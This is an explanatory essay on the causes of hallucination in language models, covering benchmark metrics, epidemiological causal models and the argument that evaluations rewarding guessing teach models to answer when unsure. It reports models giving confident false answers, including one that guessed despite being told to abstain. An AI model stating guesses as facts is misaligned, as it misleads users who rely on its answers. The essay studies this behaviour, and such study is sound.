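# The several causes of hallucination in language models, and how to decide which to fix first

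## What counts as a hallucination, how it is counted and where it can arise

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next word of a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states with confidence. It is as fluent and detailed as a correct answer, so a reader who does not already know the truth will find it hard to tell that it is false.

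Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give a typical case in their 2026 *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In November 2025 they asked three assistants what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A correct answer would have been the Production Guild of Great Britain. None abstained (declined to answer, for example by saying "I don't know"). Permission to abstain does not always help. In a test from the 2025 preprint *Why language models hallucinate*, a model was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

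Researchers disagree about why models do this. Part of the disagreement comes from people counting different things under the same name.

### Three kinds of falsehood

"Plausible" rules out gibberish, and "confidently stated" rules out answers that the model marks as guesses. The definition rightly leaves the cause open, since that is what researchers are trying to find. But it covers very different kinds of error, and a remedy for one kind can be useless against another.

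The PGGB answers are false statements about the world. Checking them means looking outside the conversation, in a reference work or on the organisation's own website.

A model can also contradict a document that the user has supplied. For example, a summary of an old newspaper article might name the present prime minister where the article names a former one. The summary may be right about who holds the office now, but it misreports the article. A checker needs only the document to find this kind of error. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compares legal work with the source documents for each task in its Harvey LAB-AA benchmark, listed in the catalogue beside its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Work that contains one material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets all the other criteria.

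Models also make errors of reasoning and counting. Kalai and colleagues give the example "There are 3 Ls in SPELL". The model makes this error because it processes text as tokens, chunks that often span several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. Training it on more facts about the world would not fix this, since the word itself is already in the text.

The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses a still broader definition, which includes anything factually incorrect, logically contradictory or without reliable grounding. Among the consequences of biased training data, it lists models that respond to Arabic prompts with ravioli and whiskey where local food and drink would fit. That is a real fault, but it is hard to call it a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem of definition by dividing all plausible outputs into valid ones and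 errors, then proving results about errors in general. Their errors include the misspelling "Greatings", which nobody would call a hallucination. This approach works well for proofs, but counting hallucinations requires a narrower rule. The two main tests below adopt one by asking short factual questions with a single right answer. They therefore measure the first kind of falsehood, and their results may not carry over to summaries or arithmetic.

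### The stages at which a cause can enter

Developers begin with data collection, gathering a very large body of text. In pretraining, the first training stage, the model learns to predict the next word of that text. Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on examples and by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. During evaluation and model selection, developers run candidate versions on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and choose which to keep. During generation, when someone uses the finished model, it writes a reply word by word, and each new word depends on the prompt and the words already written.

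Errors can arise at each of these points. The collected text may contain falsehoods or lack the fact that a user later asks for. Pretraining can add errors even where the text is perfect, because a one-off detail such as an obscure person's birthday follows no pattern that a model could learn, as Kalai and colleagues argue. Post-training may fail to remove those errors, or may teach the model to answer when it should abstain. At generation, the wording of the prompt and the randomness in picking each word can also cause errors.

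Evaluation differs from the other stages because testing a model does not change it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the preprint, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They affect hallucination indirectly, because developers use benchmark scores to choose data, training methods and the version to release. If the scores favour guessing, those choices will too. Lamba and colleagues sort ten causes under data, training and inference (their word for generation), with no separate heading for evaluation, whereas Kalai and colleagues put it near the centre of their account. The choice of stages therefore affects the diagnosis, since a cause missing from the list is easy to overlook.

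It can also be hard to tell which stage an error came from. Lamba and colleagues mention that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, produced fluent but invented medical prescriptions when the clinical information in the prompt was incomplete. They say that gaps in the data, mismatched training or the way the model generates text could each be responsible, so their scheme permits overlap. A problem in the data may cause no errors until the model is given an incomplete prompt.

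### Counting wrong answers

In the simplest case, a short question with one right answer, the model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or abstain. These three outcomes give several possible error rates, which can lead to different conclusions.

SimpleQA is a benchmark of 4,326 such questions, including one that asks in which years the general Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai and colleagues ran it on two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. On accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, o4-mini scored 20.6% and GPT-5-mini scored 16.0%. Someone who saw only those figures would conclude that the two models are about equally good, with the older one slightly ahead. The first three rows below give the published results, and the last two are calculated from them by division.

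| SimpleQA result | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right, per question asked (accuracy) | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong, per question asked | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| Abstained, per question asked | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Wrong, per question not answered correctly | 96.7% | 24.8% |
| Wrong, per question attempted | 78.9% | 56.5% |

The fourth row is the share of wrong answers divided by the combined share of wrong answers and abstentions. For o4-mini that is 76.8 / (76.8 + 2.6) = 96.7%, and for GPT-5-mini it is 20.8 / (20.8 + 63.2) = 24.8%. When o4-mini did not give the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one, whereas GPT-5-mini abstained about three times in four. Accuracy does not show this difference because it counts wrong answers and abstentions as the same failure.

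Per thousand questions, o4-mini attempted 606 more than GPT-5-mini. It got 46 more right and 560 more wrong, or roughly twelve extra wrong answers for each extra correct one. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use. It is worthwhile in a pub quiz with no penalty for errors.

The last row shows how likely an answer is to be wrong, given that the model has answered. GPT-5-mini looks much less impressive by that measure. More than half of the answers it gave were false, compared with nearly four fifths for o4-mini. The ratio between the two models is almost four to one in the fourth row and only 1.4 to one in the fifth, though both rows are based on the same replies.

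The choice of measure also affects which cause looks large. On accuracy, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini both fail on about four questions in five, which suggests that they lack knowledge. On errors per question not answered correctly, they differ widely even though they seem to know about the same amount, which suggests that the cause is their answering policy. This policy is how sure a model must be before it answers instead of abstaining. Both diagnoses fit the data, and the comparison cannot separate them cleanly because the models differ in more than their willingness to abstain.

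The exact percentages also depend on the run. In the SimpleQA figures OpenAI published from its own system card, the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions and erred on 26%, while o4-mini abstained on 1% and erred on 75%. The levels differ slightly between runs, but the contrast between the models is the same.

### The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate

Published "hallucination rates" for current models often come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built at Artificial Analysis. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out easy and ambiguous ones. Models answer without search or other tools, and are told to answer only if confident, since abstaining is better than a wrong answer.

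A second language model grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct. "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but lacks the required detail, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model is not certain without a reliable source counts as not attempted. With *c* for the number of correct answers, *p* for partially correct, *i* for incorrect and *a* for abstentions, Jackson and colleagues define three scores:

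- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is thus the measure in the fourth row of the SimpleQA table, with a small allowance for partial answers. It excludes correct answers, so a rate of 86% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 86% of the questions it did not answer correctly, not that 86% of all its answers were false.

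That figure belongs to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the benchmark, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Accuracy and hallucination rate can both be high because the hallucination rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 answered 57 correctly and about 37 wrongly (86% of the other 43), which leaves about 6 abstentions and partial answers. Accuracy reflects how much a model can recall, while the hallucination rate reflects how often it gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one. GPT-5.5 usually gave a wrong answer in those cases, even though it had been explicitly instructed to abstain when unsure.

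The share of *all* questions that a model answers wrongly is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share it did not get right. The last column below gives this figure for models tested on the original version of the benchmark. The Claude Fable figures are from the notes on Fable 5.1 that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in September.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, per question asked |
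|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24% |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the hallucination rate rose while the number of wrong answers fell by a quarter, so a press release could accurately report an improvement and a critic could accurately report a decline. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, and Claude Fable 5, a leading one from 2026, gave wrong answers to the same share of questions. Haiku could answer few questions correctly and mostly declined to answer the rest, while Fable 5 could answer many correctly and guessed at much of the rest. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, accuracy and the share of wrong answers both rose by just under two points, so the index, which is the difference between them, did not change.

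Comparing two models' hallucination rates is also difficult because each rate covers only the questions that model failed, so the two rates are based on different sets of questions. As a model improves, the questions it still fails are probably more obscure. A rise in its rate may therefore be partly due to the remaining questions, and not only to the model's habits.

A low hallucination rate can also mislead, because a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero. Its index would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 models when the benchmark appeared in November 2025, because only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's position among the leaders mainly to low hallucination rates, and OpenAI's and xAI's mainly to accuracy.

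### Where current models stand

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 of the benchmark and dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower as a result, so the new figures are not comparable with those in the table above. On Artificial Analysis' current page, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score, the new name for the index, of 67. The difference means that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, is therefore near 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, share the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Neither has one of the three highest net scores, the third of which is 64. With so few wrong answers, this means that each answered at most about two thirds of the questions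 correctly. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, but it is a tiny model by current standards and people are unlikely to use it as a source of facts.

So Fable 5.2 is the better choice for someone who wants as many correct answers as possible and can check them, and Gemini 4 is better for someone who will act on an answer without checking it. The net score favours Fable 5.2 because each wrong answer cancels one right answer, but a hospital would weight them differently. Raschka reports in *AA Intelligence Index* that Artificial Analysis itself uses other weights in its general Intelligence Index, where accuracy on this benchmark contributes 10% of the total and avoidance of hallucination 5%.

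OpenAI's recent models show that hallucination rates can change quickly and that a percentage alone conveys little. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, the forerunner of today's GPT-6.2 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Such a large drop with little new knowledge suggests a change in answering policy. OpenAI's launch post listed much lower rates for the same model, first 4.2% and a few hours later 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), which drew on archived copies. The figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time. OpenAI described the changes as fixes to give the best estimate of the available model's performance. The 2% and 51% figures measure different things, because a rate depends on which questions the testers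 ask, whether the model may search, and whether the denominator includes right answers.

Every such number also depends on the unit counted and on the grader. Short questions have one answer each, but a twenty-sentence biography with one false date can be counted as one hallucinated response out of one or as one false claim out of twenty. In their theory, Kalai and colleagues count an output as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, which will tend to make long answers look worse than short ones. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience both use a language model to grade the answers. Jackson and colleagues chose theirs because it agreed best with human graders, but Kalai and colleagues point to evidence that such graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. Neither benchmark has a category for hedged replies such as "I would guess 1837", although the definition of hallucination depends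 on confidence.

### Several causes, several remedies

The three invented birthdays could have several causes. The date may have been missing from the training text, in which case the developers could add data or give the model a search tool. The model may have stored the date but failed to produce it, in which case more data would not help and the developers should work on recall. Or the model may have been unsure and guessed because its training rewarded guessing, which calls for a different way of scoring answers. Other errors may have other causes, such as the architecture for a miscounted letter, or the way the model handles a source document for a garbled summary. Each of these explanations has advocates, and each implies a different use of money and research time.

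The same error can have more than one cause. A model that lacks a date and does not abstain will invent one. Either supplying the date or answering "I don't know" would have prevented the error, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause. A developer with a limited budget still has to choose what to fix first, and it is an open question whether explanations that name a single cause lead to bad choices.

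## How epidemiology models a disease with several causes, applied to hallucination

Epidemiologists study who gets a disease, when and where, and use the pattern to work out why. For cancer and heart disease, they rely on a model in which several conditions combine to produce each case. That model suits errors like the invented birthday, which could have been prevented in more than one way.

### From one germ to several causes

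In the nineteenth century, Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch linked particular diseases to particular microbes. According to *Causal models in epidemiology* (Vineis and Kriebel, 2006), doctors then came to think of each disease as having a single necessary cause, one without which the disease never occurs. Smallpox fits this idea best because it is easy to recognise, never occurs without its virus, and disappeared after mass vaccination.

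Vineis and Kriebel regard smallpox as an exception in fitting the view that each disease has a single cause. Doctors define a streptococcal throat infection largely by the presence of streptococcus, so finding it in every case is unsurprising. The single-cause view failed more seriously once chronic diseases became the main burden in Europe and America. Smoking causes lung cancer but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it, since some people who have never smoked get the disease and many smokers never do.

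Someone who calls hallucination simply a data problem, or simply a grading problem, is applying the older model of disease, in which each disease has one cause. That model was right for smallpox and could be right for hallucination, but applying it requires evidence that the other conditions don't matter.

### Rothman's causal pies

Early definitions considered each cause separately. *Educational note*, an article on types of causes, quotes a 1957 definition by the epidemiologist Abraham Lilienfeld, in which a factor causes a disease if the disease becomes rarer when exposure to the factor falls. In 1976, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a model in which causes act together. Vineis and Kriebel call it the main model in use.

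Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, use a light switch to introduce the idea that an effect can have several causes. A light needs a power supply, sound wiring and a working bulb, as well as a flipped switch. People think of the switch as the cause because it is the last thing to change and the light comes on immediately, but they notice the bulb's role when it burns out.

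The model has three main terms:

- A component cause is an event, condition or characteristic without which a particular case would not have occurred, or would have occurred later, with other conditions fixed.
- A sufficient cause is a set of component causes that inevitably produces the disease and contains nothing superfluous.
- A necessary cause is a component of every sufficient cause of the disease.

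Rothman drew each sufficient cause as a pie and its components as slices. The disease begins when a pie's last slice is in place. *Epidemiology and the Web of Causation* (Krieger, 1994) reprints his 1976 drawing, which has three pies with five slices each. Slice A is in all three pies, so removing it would prevent every case. Slice B is in two, so removing it would prevent only some cases. A doctor can therefore prevent cases without knowing every slice.

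Two slices of the same pie interact, because neither has its effect without the other. Rothman and Greenland give the example of a person whose balance is permanently disturbed by a head injury, and who years later slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. If the person would not have fallen without both the poor balance and the ice, the injury and the weather interacted, even though they were years apart. In the same way, a gap in a model's training data can interact with a prompt someone writes long after training.

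Interaction also means that a cause has no fixed strength. Vineis and Kriebel point out that if A, B and C form a pie, A will have a large effect in a population where B and C are common, and none where either is absent. The two small OpenAI models from the SimpleQA comparison suggest how this might apply to hallucination. When they lacked the right answer, o4-mini nearly always stated a falsehood, while GPT-5-mini usually abstained. A researcher who measured the effect of missing knowledge in one model would therefore get a poor estimate of its effect in the other.

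*Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) traces the pies to the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who described a typical cause as an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The icy path is an example. Ice alone does not break hips (insufficient), but this fall would not have happened without it (necessary to this set of conditions). The whole set was enough to break the hip (sufficient), though people also break hips in other ways (unnecessary).

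The sufficient-cause model is also closely related to the counterfactual definition of a cause, which compares what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause. Rothman and Greenland's definition of a component cause already contains that comparison. According to *Unraveling Causality*, the counterfactual approach addresses the question "what if?", while the sufficient-cause model addresses "why does it happen?"

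If a model stops inventing a birthday when it has a search tool, then the lack of search was one of the causes, but the result does not identify the others. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that several mechanisms often fit the same counterfactual effect, and concludes that Rothman's model is more useful for clarifying concepts than for drawing inferences from data. Researchers can use Rothman's pie diagrams to decide what to test, but they still need the test results as evidence.

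### Three pies for three errors

The following pies are illustrations, worked out by reasoning and not fitted to data.

A model gives "3 July" as the birthday of a little-known person, and the date is wrong. This error has three component causes: the date was rare in the training text and the model did not store it, the answering policy permits a guess at low confidence, and the model did not look the date up. Removing any one of them prevents the false answer. The user gets the right date if the model has stored it or looks it up, and "I don't know" if the policy is stricter.

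The missing lookup can be a slice of the pie even though it is an absence. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* includes an example where one slice is the absence of a factor. Chance needs a slice too, because a random guess at a birthday will be right about once in 365 tries. Shimonovich and colleagues put a slice for unknown factors in each of their pies for tuberculosis, and bad luck can go in a similar slice here.

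The first slice combines the date's rarity with the model's later failure to store it. Vineis and Kriebel criticize Rothman's pies for ignoring the order of events, and that order matters here. A model may store a rare fact or fail to store a common one. Strictly, the failure to store belongs in the pie, and rarity is one of the causes of that failure.

The second error is an example of what researchers call the reversal curse. A model may correctly name a footballer's mother, then give a false name when asked who that woman's son is. A first attempt at the pie would include a stored fact, a question in an unfamiliar direction and no abstention. It must also include no lookup, because a search could have found the son.

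The stored fact is not a component cause by Rothman's definition, because removing it does not prevent the error. If the model had never stored the relationship, it would still have given a false name, for the same reason as in the birthday example. The stored fact is still worth recording because it affects the choice of remedy. Adding more copies of a fact that the model has already stored, in the same direction, may do little good.

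In the third example, a user asks for a description of a photograph, but the upload has failed. The model describes a beach. One slice is the missing image, and the other is the model's tendency to complete whatever task the user sets. More knowledge of the world would not help, because the model never received the photograph.

| Role in the error | Invented birthday | Failed reverse question | Image that never arrived |
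|---|---|---|---|
| Memory does not supply the answer | The model did not store the date | The model stored the fact but does not produce it from this direction | Memory could not supply it |
| No other source supplies it | No lookup | No lookup | The image is missing |
| The model answers anyway | Its answering policy permits a guess | Its answering policy permits a guess | It has a habit of completing the task |

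Answering without good grounds, the bottom row, appears in all three errors, so it looks like a necessary cause of hallucination. If so, its attributable fraction, the share of cases that would disappear without it, is 100%. Advocates of better abstention might take that as proof that this is the main cause.

The result follows partly from the definition, because a model that abstains has stated nothing that could be false. The definition guarantees the link, as it does with the streptococcus and the sore throat. But it doesn't guarantee that developers can change this slice without unacceptable side effects. A stricter policy may also suppress correct answers, and it never supplies a missing date.

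The bottom row may also describe more than one cause. A model's threshold for guessing a date may have little to do with whether it checks that a photograph has arrived. If the two are separate, a developer could fix one without changing the other. To find out, researchers could train a model to abstain on unknown birthdays and then test it on missing images.

### What lists of causes leave out

Surveys of hallucination usually accept that it has several causes, but few model how the causes combine. Lamba and colleagues write that hallucinations rarely come from a single mechanism, giving the example of biased training data interacting with unstable methods of choosing words. Yet their main table pairs each of ten root causes with one trigger and one kind of error. Pairing a cause with a trigger is a start, because together they make a causal pie with two slices. But some of the triggers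 only restate the cause. The trigger for "extrapolation beyond training data", for example, is a query unlike the training data. And because each cause has its own row, the table can't show causes combining, as when a fact missing from the training data leads to errors only under a loose answering policy.

Removing one slice is enough to stop a pie from causing an error. A search tool that works at generation, for example, would prevent the invented birthday even if the training data and the answering policy stayed as they were. The interaction of causes therefore does not support Lamba and colleagues' inference that effective solutions must address several stages of a model's development at once. Working on several stages can still be justified, because different errors have different pies and real remedies remove a slice only some of the time, but neither reason means that every error needs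 a combination of remedies.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list four "interconnected" sources of hallucination: mathematical limits on what any program can compute or learn, flaws in the data, benchmarks that reward confident answers, and a trade-off between creativity and accuracy. They conclude that hallucination is an intrinsic property of language models.

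One of the proofs by Mohsin and colleagues concerns the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer it correctly in every case. Mohsin and colleagues show that a language model that tries to do so must therefore be wrong on infinitely many inputs. But their theorem allows the model only two outputs, yes and no. A model that can also say "I don't know" need not give any false answers, though it will leave many questions open. They acknowledge this choice, writing that a refusal "reveals incompleteness". In Rothman's terms, the permanent mathematical limit is one slice and the assumption that the model always answers is another, and the false answers depend on both.

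### Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints

A pie is a hypothesis, so epidemiologists need a way to decide whether a suspected slice belongs in it. The best-known guide comes from a lecture by the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill. *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965) lists nine "viewpoints" to consider before treating an association as cause and effect. Later users turned them into a checklist, although Hill rejected hard-and-fast rules and said that none of the nine was required. The second column below adapts them to hallucination.

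| Viewpoint | Question about a suspected cause of hallucination | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more often do models err when the factor is present? | Partly, because the size depends on the other slices |
| Consistency | Does the link hold across models and methods of testing? | Yes, if the methods really differ |
| Specificity | Does the factor affect the errors it should affect, and no others? | Yes, as a check on other explanations |
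| Temporality | Did the factor come before the error? | Yes |
| Biological gradient | Does more of the factor bring more errors? | Yes, if experimenters set the dose |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Weakly |
| Coherence | Does the explanation fit other knowledge about models? | Weakly |
| Experiment | Does the error rate change when someone changes the factor? | Yes, better than in medicine |
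| Analogy | Do similar factors have similar effects? | Weakly, as a source of ideas |

Experiment transfers best to language models. Medical researchers cannot observe the same patient both with and without an exposure, so they compare groups. Shimonovich and colleagues explain that this works only if the groups would have had the same risk under the same exposure. A tester can ask the same language model the same question twice and change only an instruction or the access to a search tool. Replies vary by chance, so the tester has to repeat each version many times, but using the same model avoids the unknown differences that can exist between patients.

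Retraining allows the same kind of comparison for causes in the data, but it costs much more. It is usually unaffordable for the largest models, so researchers train small ones and then have to ask whether the result also applies to large ones.

An experiment can produce the predicted result even when the hypothesis is wrong. Rothman and Greenland imagine someone who believes that swamp gas causes malaria and tests the idea by draining some swamps. Malaria falls in those areas, but because mosquitoes have lost their breeding grounds. A developer who adds thousands of biographies to the training data and then sees fewer invented birthdays could also misidentify the cause. The model may have stored more dates, or many sentences in the new material, such as "her date of birth is unknown", may have taught it to abstain.

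Specificity offers a way to tell these apart. Hill warned against relying on it too much because one cause can have many effects. Shimonovich and colleagues suggest using it more narrowly, by checking an outcome that the suspected cause should not affect. In their example, drinking alcohol might raise the risk of tuberculosis, but it does not cause head lice. If head lice are still more common among drinkers after a study adjusts for overcrowding, overcrowding is probably still distorting its results. For the biographies, the equivalent outcome is wrong answers about birthdays that the new data did not contain. If the model stored more dates, these errors should stay about as common as before. If they also fall, and abstentions rise, the answering policy has probably changed.

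Hill's gradient is useful in an experiment but can mislead in observational data. Hill was impressed that lung cancer deaths among doctors rose steadily with smoking, from 0.07 per thousand a year in non-smokers to 2.27 in those who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day. But Shimonovich and colleagues warn that a third factor can easily produce such a pattern. Models may make fewer errors on facts that appear often in the training data, but those facts also tend to concern famous people and to appear in many different wordings. To separate the effect of repetition from that of varied wording, an experimenter can invent facts and control how often each one appears and in how many wordings.

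In judging consistency, Hill gave little weight to repeats of the same study and much more to similar results from different methods. Ten benchmarks that all use language models as graders could share the same error. Temporality is easier to check because developers can keep dated records of training. A benchmark that appeared after a model was finished cannot have caused that model to guess.

Judgments of plausibility, coherence and analogy depend heavily on what people already believe. Hill quoted a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it ridiculous for a ship's passenger to blame typhus on vermin, which did carry the disease. Researchers understand the inner workings of language models poorly, so their sense of what is plausible deserves similar caution.

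### Krieger's objection: who made the web?

Nancy Krieger criticizes multicausal thinking as a whole. In 1960 Brian MacMahon, Thomas Pugh and Johannes Ipsen published a textbook that described disease as the product of a "web of causation". In their example, hepatitis virus in syringes caused an outbreak of jaundice among patients being treated for syphilis. Their diagram linked the virus and the injections to clinics, medical knowledge and the patients' economic circumstances.

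Krieger asks where the spider is, because the textbook did not explain why its web included those factors and not others, or what had produced them. The diagram gave the economy the same kind of box as an injection, which in her view draws attention to whatever is closest to the disease and easiest to treat in one person at a time. She makes the same criticism of Rothman's pies, which also don't explain what produced their component causes.

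The objection applies to the pies for hallucination. The slice "the answering policy permits a guess" does not explain how the policy came about. Kalai and colleagues attribute it to benchmarks that reward guessing. One could then ask why developers compete on those benchmarks.

MacMahon and his colleagues wrote that preventing a disease does not require fully understanding its causes, since breaking the chain of causes at any point prevents it. Similarly, a hospital can give its AI assistant a search tool now to reduce hallucination, without first understanding how the industry chooses its benchmarks.

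That works for the hospital but less well for a company that will train another model next year. If the company corrects one model's answering policy but not the scoring that produced it, the next model may have the same fault. Krieger draws on the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, who distinguished the causes of individual cases from the causes of how common a disease is in a population. The pies cover only the causes of individual cases. To explain why generations of models guess, researchers also need to study how developers train and select them. *Causal webs in epidemiology*, a later response to Krieger, calls for evidence that a factor makes a difference and evidence that a mechanism connects it to the outcome, a standard that also seems right for hallucination.

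### Broadbent's objection: compared with what?

In *Causation and models of disease in epidemiology* (2009), the philosopher Alex Broadbent criticises the single-cause model of disease, but argues that a multifactorial model has to do more than reject it. He objects that a multifactorial model can become a mere list of factors. His alternative, the contrastive model, requires the causes of a disease to explain a difference between cases (people who have it) and controls (people who do not).

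Listing too many causes of a disease can distort priorities, just as assuming a single cause can. In *Defining Neglected Disease*, Broadbent argues that multifactorial thinking has supported a mistaken belief that diseases such as yaws persist mainly for lack of research. Penicillin cures yaws, an infection of bone and soft tissue, and India eliminated it with existing methods, so a new drug is unlikely to be the best use of money elsewhere.

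Rothman's model can be partly defended because, unlike a list, it includes a factor as a slice only if the case would not have occurred without it. This test excludes irrelevant factors but still leaves far more causes than anyone could act on. For example, the language model would not have invented the birthday without electricity or a user who asked for it.

When an effect has several causes, comparing cases reveals only the causes that differ between them. Rothman and Greenland describe yellow shanks, a trait that appears in certain fowl that eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one of them and calls it genetic. Another farmer owns only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and blames the diet. Both are right about their own flocks, but the trait requires both the genes and the corn. The first farmer's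 birds differ only in strain, and the second's only in diet.

Some disagreements about hallucination have the same form. Why did the model invent this birthday?

- Compared with the birthday of a famous person, which it gets right, the cause is that this date was rare in the training data.
- Compared with the same model under an instruction that makes it abstain, the cause is its answering policy.
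- Compared with the same model using a search engine, the cause is that it did not look the date up.

All three answers can be true of one error. A data specialist and a grading specialist may each be right about their own comparison and wrong to think that it refutes the other's. It helps to name the comparison before naming the cause. "Missing data causes hallucination" is hard to test, but researchers can check whether a particular model gives more wrong answers about people who appear once in its training data than about people who appear a hundred times.

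Hill's approach helps decide which comparison to make, which the rule leaves open. He was interested in prevention, and his decisive question was whether changing the suspected cause would change how often the harm occurs. A developer should therefore prefer comparisons with something achievable, such as the same model with a search tool or after another month of training, over comparisons with a model that has stored every fact. People will still disagree, for example over how many correct answers would be lost under a stricter policy, but experiments can answer such questions.

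### Testing the analogy

No published study appears to fit Rothman's model to hallucination. The paper with the closest title, *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026), studies AI as an exposure that affects people's health, not faults in AI itself. *The causal pie model* does take the pies outside medicine, applying them to evolutionary biology and ecology. It says they provide a shared vocabulary and quickly show what different cases have in common, but do not by themselves yield results that more specific models would miss.

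For hallucination, then, the pies are an analogy, and part of it is open to testing. If two factors belong to the same pie, they should produce more errors together than the sum of their separate effects. Epidemiologists measure this with a synergy index, which *Evaluating synergistic effects among multiple factors in disease causation* extends to any number of factors. For two factors it is:

*S* = (*R*₁₁ − *R*₀₀) / [(*R*₁₀ − *R*₀₀) + (*R*₀₁ − *R*₀₀)]

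Here *R* is the share of questions a model answers wrongly. The first subscript is 1 if the facts are rare in the training data and 0 if they are common. The second is 1 if the answering policy permits guesses and 0 if not.

In an invented example, an experiment finds 2% wrong answers with common facts and a strict policy, 5% with rare facts and a strict policy, 4% with common facts and a loose policy, and 60% with rare facts and a loose policy. Compared with the 2% baseline, rare facts alone add 3 percentage points, a loose policy alone adds 2, and both together add 58, so *S* = 58 / (3 + 2) = 11.6. A value above 1 supports putting the two factors in one pie, while a value near 1 would count against it and would suggest that data specialists and grading specialists are working on largely separate problems.

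Adding the search tool as a third factor would take eight conditions instead of four, which is still a small experiment for the field. An answering policy is harder to handle because it is a matter of degree, while the pies treat each slice as present or absent. A model might guess at 40% confidence and abstain at 10%, so an experimenter would have to test several thresholds, and the index could differ at each one.

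## Check for facts that are missing or rare in the training data

The model may have invented the birthday because its training text contains a wrong date or lacks the right one. False text causes some errors, since models repeat common misconceptions. But Kalai and colleagues proved that even a model trained on a finite body of entirely true text will still produce falsehoods after pretraining. A developer can estimate how many by counting the facts that appear only once in the text.

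### Why true text still leads to false output

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes errors, and neither does one that only recites passages from its error-free training text. But both fail at pretraining, which aims to match the probabilities of real text, including text the model has not seen. A model with unlimited data could match those probabilities exactly and would also make no errors. The proof therefore has to deal with realistic models, which learn from a large but limited sample.

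Kalai and colleagues do this by comparing writing with an easier task, which is to answer the question "Is this response valid?" Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the same source as the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If the probability is above a certain threshold, the statement counts as marked valid, and otherwise as marked false. The misclassification rate is the share of items that the model marks wrongly. Theorem 1 connects it to the model's own writing:

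error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*

- The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false.
- |*V*| is the number of plausible statements that are valid, and |*E*| is the number that are errors. The ratio is small when each truth has many false rivals, as a birthday does. The threshold in the test is 1/|*E*|.
- *δ* (delta) concerns the statements whose probability under the model is above the threshold. It is the gap between how often they occur in the model's output and how often they occur in real text.

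For example, suppose there are 1,000 people, each text states one person's birthday, and every person appears equally often. There are 1,000 possible true statements and 364,000 false ones, because each person has 364 wrong dates. The training text covers only 800 of the people. The model learns those 800 birthdays, and for each of the other 200 people, it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates.

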